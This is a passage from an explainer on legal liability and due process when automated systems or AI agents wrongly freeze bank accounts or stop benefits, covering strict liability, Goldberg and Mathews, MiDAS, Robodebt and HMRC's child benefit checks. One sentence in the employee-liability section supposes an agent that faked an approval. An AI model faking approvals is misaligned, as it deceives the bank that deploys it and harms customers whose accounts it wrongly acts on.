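General liability and professional liability policies may now exclude AI. Since January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, has offered them optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. These could leave a company without cover if an agent writes a defamatory fraud marker. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for professional liability and some other policies, covering any actual or alleged use of AI. Other insurers sell policies specifically for AI errors. Before relying on a vendor's indemnity,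 a bank should check which of these exclusions or AI policies the vendor has.

### Should the law treat AI agents differently?

Legal scholars mostly agree that a company should answer for the AI it uses. They disagree about whether it should pay for every mistake or only for careless ones.

#### Treating the software like an employee

Employers generally have to pay for wrongs their staff commit at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Anat Lior argues for applying the same approach to AI in *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020). In *Employed Algorithms* (2023), Mihailis Diamantis makes a related proposal that companies answer for algorithms they control and benefit from. Under such rules, a customer whose account was frozen by mistake wouldn't need to work out which manager or engineer was at fault.

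A bank might object that employers aren't usually liable when an employee does something far outside the job, and that an agent that faked an approval did the same. Accepting this argument would bring back much of the defence that AB316 abolished. Noam Kolt argues in *Governing AI Agents* (2025) that the usual ways to manage a human agent, such as incentives and monitoring, may work poorly on software that acts very quickly and makes decisions people can't interpret. This is a reason to doubt that the bank can supervise the agent like an employee, but it doesn't show that the customer should bear the cost.

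An employee who freezes an account as the contract allows has committed no wrong, so the employer owes nothing. Treating the agent like that employee would leave the bakery's owner no better off.

#### Strict liability

Under strict liability, the bank would pay for every wrongful freeze, however careful it had been. This could change which accounts it freezes. In the earlier example, a freeze would either prevent a $2,700 fraud loss or cost an innocent customer $300, so the threshold for freezing was a 10% probability of fraud. But if only one in 20 wrongly frozen customers obtains the $300 in compensation, a wrongful freeze costs the bank $15 on average. Assuming the bank would otherwise bear the whole fraud loss, it would save money by freezing any account with a probability of fraud above about 0.6%. If it had to pay every innocent customer the full $300, its threshold would also be 10%.

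Strict liability could also make banks too cautious about stopping fraud. If victims bear half the fraud loss, the bank saves only $1,350 by preventing it. Its threshold for freezing an account rises to about 18%, so it would leave open some accounts that it should freeze. The rule therefore works best where banks also have to refund fraud victims. Banks might also turn away customers with unusual income, because mistakes about them would be more expensive.

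Ryan Abbott's *The Reasonable Computer* (2018) argues that if a company is strictly liable for software but liable for staff only when they are careless, it may keep using staff who make more mistakes. Suppose employees wrongly freeze 100 accounts, 20 of them through carelessness, and an agent would wrongly freeze 87. At $300 for each freeze it is liable for, the bank would owe $6,000 for the employees' mistakes and $26,100 for the agent's. Abbott would judge software by a negligence standard where it replaces people and is safer than they are. Another solution is to make the bank strictly liable for all wrongful freezes, whether an employee or an agent imposes them.

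#### The same duty of care

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that a company shouldn't be able to lower its duty of care by replacing a person with AI. They say courts should judge software by objective standards, such as what a reasonable person would have done, because software has no intentions. This would help where a customer has to prove malice over a false fraud marker. It would help less with a frozen account, where the usual obstacles are the contract and the limits on claims for financial loss.

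A more radical proposal would make the software itself liable. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider giving the most advanced robots legal status as "electronic persons". Opponents replied that this could shield manufacturers from responsibility. An agent can pay damages only with money a company provides, so the account holder would gain nothing from suing the agent instead of the bank.

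For small losses, a fixed payment might help customers more than any of these theories. The bank could pay, say, $50 for each day or part of a day that an innocent customer's account stayed frozen after the first 24 hours. The bakery's owner would get $150 without having to prove a loss, and could still claim any loss above that amount. But the bank would have a reason not to admit that a freeze was wrong, so someone independent would have to decide disputed cases.

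### What is the bakery's claim worth?

A lawyer who charges $300 an hour and spends four hours on the case costs $1,200, which is more than the owner lost. In the United States, each side usually pays its own lawyer, and in England the winner of a small claim can rarely recover legal fees.

Many places have small claims courts where people can represent themselves. The filing fee and the owner's time might cost $375 in total. If the owner can't recover that cost, suing for the full $1,150 makes financial sense only if the chance of winning is above about 33%. If the owner can claim only the $250 in charges, they would lose money even if they won.

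| Claim | What the owner could recover | Main obstacle | Worth suing over alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Up to $1,150, or $250 without the lost profit | The clause that allows freezes | Only for the full amount, without a lawyer |
| Negligence | Probably nothing | The loss is purely financial | No |
| False fraud marker | Little of the $1,150, which came from the freeze | Qualified privilege; limited protection for business accounts | Only if the marker causes further losses |
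| Article 82 GDPR | Up to $1,150, plus something for distress | Proving that the breach caused the loss | Possibly, without a lawyer |
| Unfair practices | Nothing in the EU; varies between US states | Many of the laws protect only consumers or exempt banks | Rarely |
| Product Liability Directive | Nothing | The loss isn't on the directive's list | No |

For a UK owner, the Financial Ombudsman Service is a better option than court. It handles complaints from small businesses as well as consumers, charges them nothing, and can order a bank to pay compensation if the customer accepts its decision. It decides what is fair and reasonable in the circumstances, so a broad freeze clause doesn't automatically defeat the complaint.

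Elsewhere, customers may need to combine their claims. If the same faulty prompt had cost 2,000 businesses an average of $1,150, their losses would total $2.3 million, enough to interest a law firm. But each business would have a different loss and a different explanation for its payments, which makes it harder for a court to hear the claims together. Many US account agreements also prohibit class actions and require individual arbitration, a private procedure that replaces court.

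## What changes when the institution is a public body?

A US bank can freeze an account without a hearing if its contract allows it. A public agency that stops a benefit also has to obey the Constitution, which forbids the government from taking someone's property without "due process of law", meaning a fair procedure. Since 1970 the Supreme Court has treated benefits that someone is legally entitled to as a kind of property. Public bodies in the UK and the EU also have to treat people fairly before or soon after deciding against them.

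Agencies have powers that banks lack. An agency that decides someone has committed benefit fraud may be able to fine them, keep their tax refund and take part of their wages.

### When does the hearing have to come first?

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that New York City had to offer a hearing before stopping someone's welfare payments, because a person wrongly cut off may have nothing to live on while they wait. The city had been giving seven days' notice and a chance to object in writing, but no hearing until after the payments stopped. The Court also required that recipients be told the reasons, be able to speak and question witnesses, and get a decision from someone who didn't make the original one.

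The Court required less in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), which concerned disability benefits. The agency had told George Eldridge its tentative conclusion and let him reply in writing before it stopped his payments. That was enough, because disability benefits don't depend on poverty and the decisions rest largely on medical reports. The Court said judges should weigh three things:

- how much the decision matters to the person
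- the risk of a mistake, and how far extra safeguards would reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

Judges assess the risk across cases in general, so an agent's measured error rate is relevant evidence.

Suppose the bakery lays off an assistant, who receives $400 a week in unemployment benefits. A state agency's AI agent finds wages on the assistant's record and suspends the claim at once. An appeal takes six weeks. The agency could instead send the assistant the evidence, allow two weeks for a reply and have a trained employee decide.

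The recipient's interest is strong because the benefit is their only income. As for the risk, suppose 40 of every 100 such suspensions are wrong and the extra steps would prevent 30 of them. Those 30 people would otherwise wait six weeks for $2,400 each, or $72,000 in total. The government would spend $6,000 on staff time, at $60 a case. It would also pay the 60 ineligible people for two more weeks, losing $24,000 if it recovered half of that money.

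A court would probably require the notice and the reply first, because back pay doesn't undo an eviction. It wouldn't simply compare $72,000 with $30,000, since the state would eventually pay the $72,000 anyway. If only one suspension in 100 were wrong, the argument for the safeguards would be much weaker, because they would cost over $45,000 and help one person at most. The answer could also change if a thief had made the claim in someone else's name, because the agency would have little chance of recovering the money.

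### MiDAS in Michigan

The main tests of these principles involve software that predates language-model agents. Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to identify fraud and impose penalties. It followed logic trees, fixed series of questions with a set result for each answer. According to Justia's summary of a later court case, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the system found fraud if someone failed to return a questionnaire or chose certain multiple-choice answers. The agency sent many questionnaires to online accounts that people had stopped checking once their benefits ended, so failing to reply was weak evidence of fraud.

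The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) describes how the agency accused Grant Bauserman of fraud in December 2014, nine months after his benefits ended, and demanded $19,910. He protested on time, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015. In September it read the information he had sent, declared its findings "null and void" and later returned his money.

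The agency eventually re-checked 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. It reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that MiDAS had made alone, and 44% of the 22,589 that MiDAS had passed to an investigator (*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017). In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't meant to deceive anyone, so the heavy penalties for fraud shouldn't have applied.

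The investigators' lower error rate doesn't prove that they corrected the software, because they may have received different kinds of cases. They also worked with a faulty agency rule that spread people's quarterly wages evenly over every week of the quarter, so someone who worked for two months and then claimed benefits appeared to have worked while claiming. This error accounted for 72% of the first 6,872 reversals in cases with staff involvement, according to the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). A reviewer who follows the same wrong rule as the software will usually make the same mistake, even without automation bias.

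The penalties also brought in money. MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017) reports that the agency's penalty and interest fund grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years. This income gave officials less reason to look for mistakes, though it doesn't show that they wanted false findings.

#### Compensation from the state

Bauserman and others sued the agency for taking their money without a fair procedure. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held, by four votes to three, that people can claim damages from the state for breaches of its constitution. They cannot do so if the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government, or if another branch already provides an adequate remedy, but neither exception applied here. The state can also be liable when its staff act outside official policy. Two of the dissenting judges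 thought that only the legislature could create such a claim. The third would have kept the lower courts' test and refused damages under it.

Michigan settled for $20 million. Carr (2024) reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that the settlement covered about 3,000 of the roughly 40,000 people the system had wrongly accused. They received an average of about $6,700 each before legal fees, on top of refunds the agency had already promised. Some had lost their homes or gone bankrupt. Dwyer (2022) reported that only people whose money the state first took on or after 9 March 2015 qualified. Claimants had six months to take action against the state, so many of the earliest victims got nothing from the settlement.

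#### The contractors

A separate federal lawsuit, *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al*, also targeted companies that had worked on MiDAS. Two of them, FAST Enterprises and CSG Government Solutions, argued that the Constitution restricts governments, not private firms. In 2022, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan rejected that argument. The companies' employees had worked alongside state staff, used state email addresses and reported to a state manager. The judge concluded that the companies were so "entwined" with the agency that people could sue them as if they were part of the state.

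That let the claims continue, but the claimants still had to prove that the companies had caused their losses. The judge had also refused to let them sue on behalf of everyone affected, which left four people. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for two agency supervisors because the procedures available to those four hadn't violated any clearly established law. The ruling didn't decide whether the contractors were liable, and no published judgment appears to have ordered FAST or CSG to pay.

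### Robodebt in Australia

Australia's welfare agency made the averaging mistake on a much larger scale. From 2015, it compared the income people had reported every two weeks with the annual income in their tax records. If the figures didn't match and the person didn't explain why, the software could divide the annual income by 26 and treat the result as their income for every two-week period.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses their job and correctly reports no income for the other 13 fortnights. Their annual income is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. Under a simplified rule that cuts the benefit by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150, the software calculates that they should have received A$425 less each fortnight. Over 13 fortnights, this creates a debt of A$5,525, although they owe nothing.

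Averaging annual income works only if someone earns the same amount all year, and people who need benefits for part of a year usually don't. Staff had previously investigated differences in reported income, sometimes by asking employers. Under Robodebt, people had to find old payslips and disprove the debt themselves.

A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging had no proper legal basis, but officials went ahead without changing the law. The Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the agency pursued them for debts. It recommended that the government explain its automated decisions in plain language, give people a clear way to challenge them and let independent experts examine the rules used to make them.

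The government had claimed at least A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million. It repaid that money, cancelled the remaining debts and agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation under a settlement that a court approved in 2021. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million. Unlike the Michigan settlement, the repayments reached most of the people who had paid.

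### Child benefit in the UK

The UK's tax authority, HMRC, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. In August 2025 it began using airline data to find parents who had moved abroad. By October it had stopped payments to 23,794 families and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK. One mother lost her payments after a five-day trip to New York with her son, according to the BBC's *HMRC to review suspending 23,500 child benefit payments*.

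The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) found that 14,156 of the families, or 59%, were eligible after all. HMRC had confirmed 38% as ineligible, and the rest were still open in April 2026. The 59% may be slightly too high, because HMRC began accepting phone explanations without documents. Ineligible findings can also be wrong. About 14% of those in the pilot were later overturned on appeal, according to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*.

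The data recorded planned departures, so a family that cancelled a trip could look as if it had left the country. Families who flew out and came back by ferry, or across the land border into Northern Ireland, could look as if they had never returned. HMRC knew about some of these gaps. In the pilot, experienced staff had first checked payroll records and removed people who still had a job in the UK. HMRC dropped that check for the full launch because it had to use temporary staff and thought they would find it too difficult. When HMRC brought back a simpler version in the autumn, the check cleared 5,327 families.

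HMRC told the auditors that staff, not software, had decided on every suspension. If so, the rules on solely automated decisions didn't apply. But the staff acted before the family had replied and without the payroll records, so they had little chance of noticing a mistake.

Asking first would have cost HMRC very little. A family with two children receives about £195 a month at 2026–27 rates. If all 9,010 confirmed ineligible families had two children and had received an extra month's payment, HMRC would have paid out about £1.8 million, or 3% of the £60 million it estimates the operation saved. It could have tried to recover some of that.

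HMRC restarted the checks in March 2026 with changes meant to address most of these problems. Families now have at least a month to reply before payments stop. Staff check payroll records first, and HMRC has cut the evidence it asks for and added ferry and rail data. It initially limited itself to 50 new cases a week, then raised the limit to 100. HMRC backdated payments to eligible families, but by April it had paid only £3,200 in compensation, to 51 people.

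### What carries over to AI agents?

An AI agent could avoid some of these mistakes by noticing that quarterly wages don't show which weeks someone worked and asking the employer for weekly figures. But if the agency's policy requires averaging wages, the agent may do so as reliably as MiDAS did and write a more convincing explanation. Agencies therefore need to check that a policy is lawful and makes sense before they give it to an agent.

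The policy should also cover claimants who don't respond. An agency may eventually have to stop paying them because it can't confirm that they are eligible. But failing to respond doesn't justify a finding of fraud, which depends on intent. An AI agent can collect evidence of intent, but a human official should hear the claimant's explanation before making that finding.

The UK case is also a warning against changing a process after its pilot without retesting it. HMRC piloted a process that included a payroll check, then launched one without it. The Home Office also searched five years of travel data instead of one year, which HMRC noticed only after the launch. Replacing an agent's language model or removing one of its look-up tools could have a similar effect. An agency can catch this by running the pilot's cases through the new version before using it to stop anyone's payments.

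### Are agencies using agents yet?

Public agencies have begun to use agents in fraud cases, but in most published examples the agents help staff. *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the US tax authority is testing an agent that does "rote" tasks after something else has flagged a possible fraud.

Other agencies use AI to choose cases, though not necessarily AI agents. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* reports that Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have invested in AI that flags possible errors in SNAP, the federal food benefit. Most states with an error rate of at least 6% will eventually have to pay 5% to 15% of the benefits themselves, so they have a strong reason to find errors. The national error rate was 10.62% in 2025, including underpayments and honest mistakes. A state can reduce its overpayments by making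 checks more accurate or by making benefits harder to get.

SNAP already has a safeguard similar to the one in *Goldberg*. A household normally gets ten days' notice before a benefit cut and can keep its benefits until a hearing if it requests one in time. These rules apply whether software or an employee found the problem.

An April 2025 memo from the White House budget office set minimum safeguards for federal agencies' use of AI that has a major effect on people's rights or access to benefits. Agencies must test such systems before use, monitor them, train the people who oversee them and offer a human review or appeal where appropriate. Officials can waive these requirements in some cases, and the memo doesn't require agencies to publish how often each system is wrong.

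Agencies also need enough staff to do the reviews. An IT official at the Agriculture Department, which oversees SNAP, said cuts had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will, October 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). State employees handle SNAP claims, so this doesn't mean that software decides them. The agency that runs Medicare hopes to quadruple its suspensions of healthcare providers within six months (Robles, 2026, *CMS hopes to quadruple provider suspensions over next six months, official says*). If four times as many providers appeal, the agency will need more reviewers or the appeals will take longer.

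### Is it easier to get compensation from the state?

People can usually recover a wrongly stopped benefit by appealing, without having to overcome a contract clause like the one that protects the bakery's bank. Compensation for consequences such as eviction is often harder to get.

| Who made the mistake | Main route | Compensation beyond the missing money | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private bank | Contract or data protection claim | Possible | The clause that allows freezes |
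| US state agency | Benefit appeal, then a constitutional claim | Possible in Michigan; varies elsewhere | State immunity |
| US state official | Federal civil rights claim | Possible | Qualified immunity |
| Contractor working closely with a US state | Federal civil rights claim | Possible | Proving that it acted as part of the state and caused the loss |
| UK public body | Appeal or judicial review | Rare, apart from voluntary payments | No general right to damages for an unlawful decision |

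US states are generally immune from federal claims for damages. The Institute for Justice's *Michigan* explains that the state's courts don't accept immunity as a defence to claims under the state constitution. Other states have different rules. Suing the federal government is harder still. In *Schweiker v. Chilicky* (1988), the Supreme Court held that people who had wrongly lost disability benefits could not sue officials for damages, because Congress had already provided an appeal process. The Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2022) notes that *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) all but ended new claims of this kind.

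Qualified immunity protects individual officials unless they violated a right that earlier law had clearly established. The *Cahoo* supervisors won on this ground. The immunity could also protect officials who introduce AI agents, because courts have had little chance to rule on similar facts. It wouldn't stop a court from ordering the agency to change its procedure.

Private companies usually can't rely on qualified immunity, so a contractor may be easier to sue than the officials who hired it. The claimant also doesn't need a contract with the company, an advantage over a bank customer who wants to sue the bank's vendor. But the *Cahoo* judge relied on how closely FAST and CSG had worked with the state. A model developer that sells the same language model to thousands of customers, and never deals with the agency's staff, would have a much better argument that it wasn't acting as part of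 the state.
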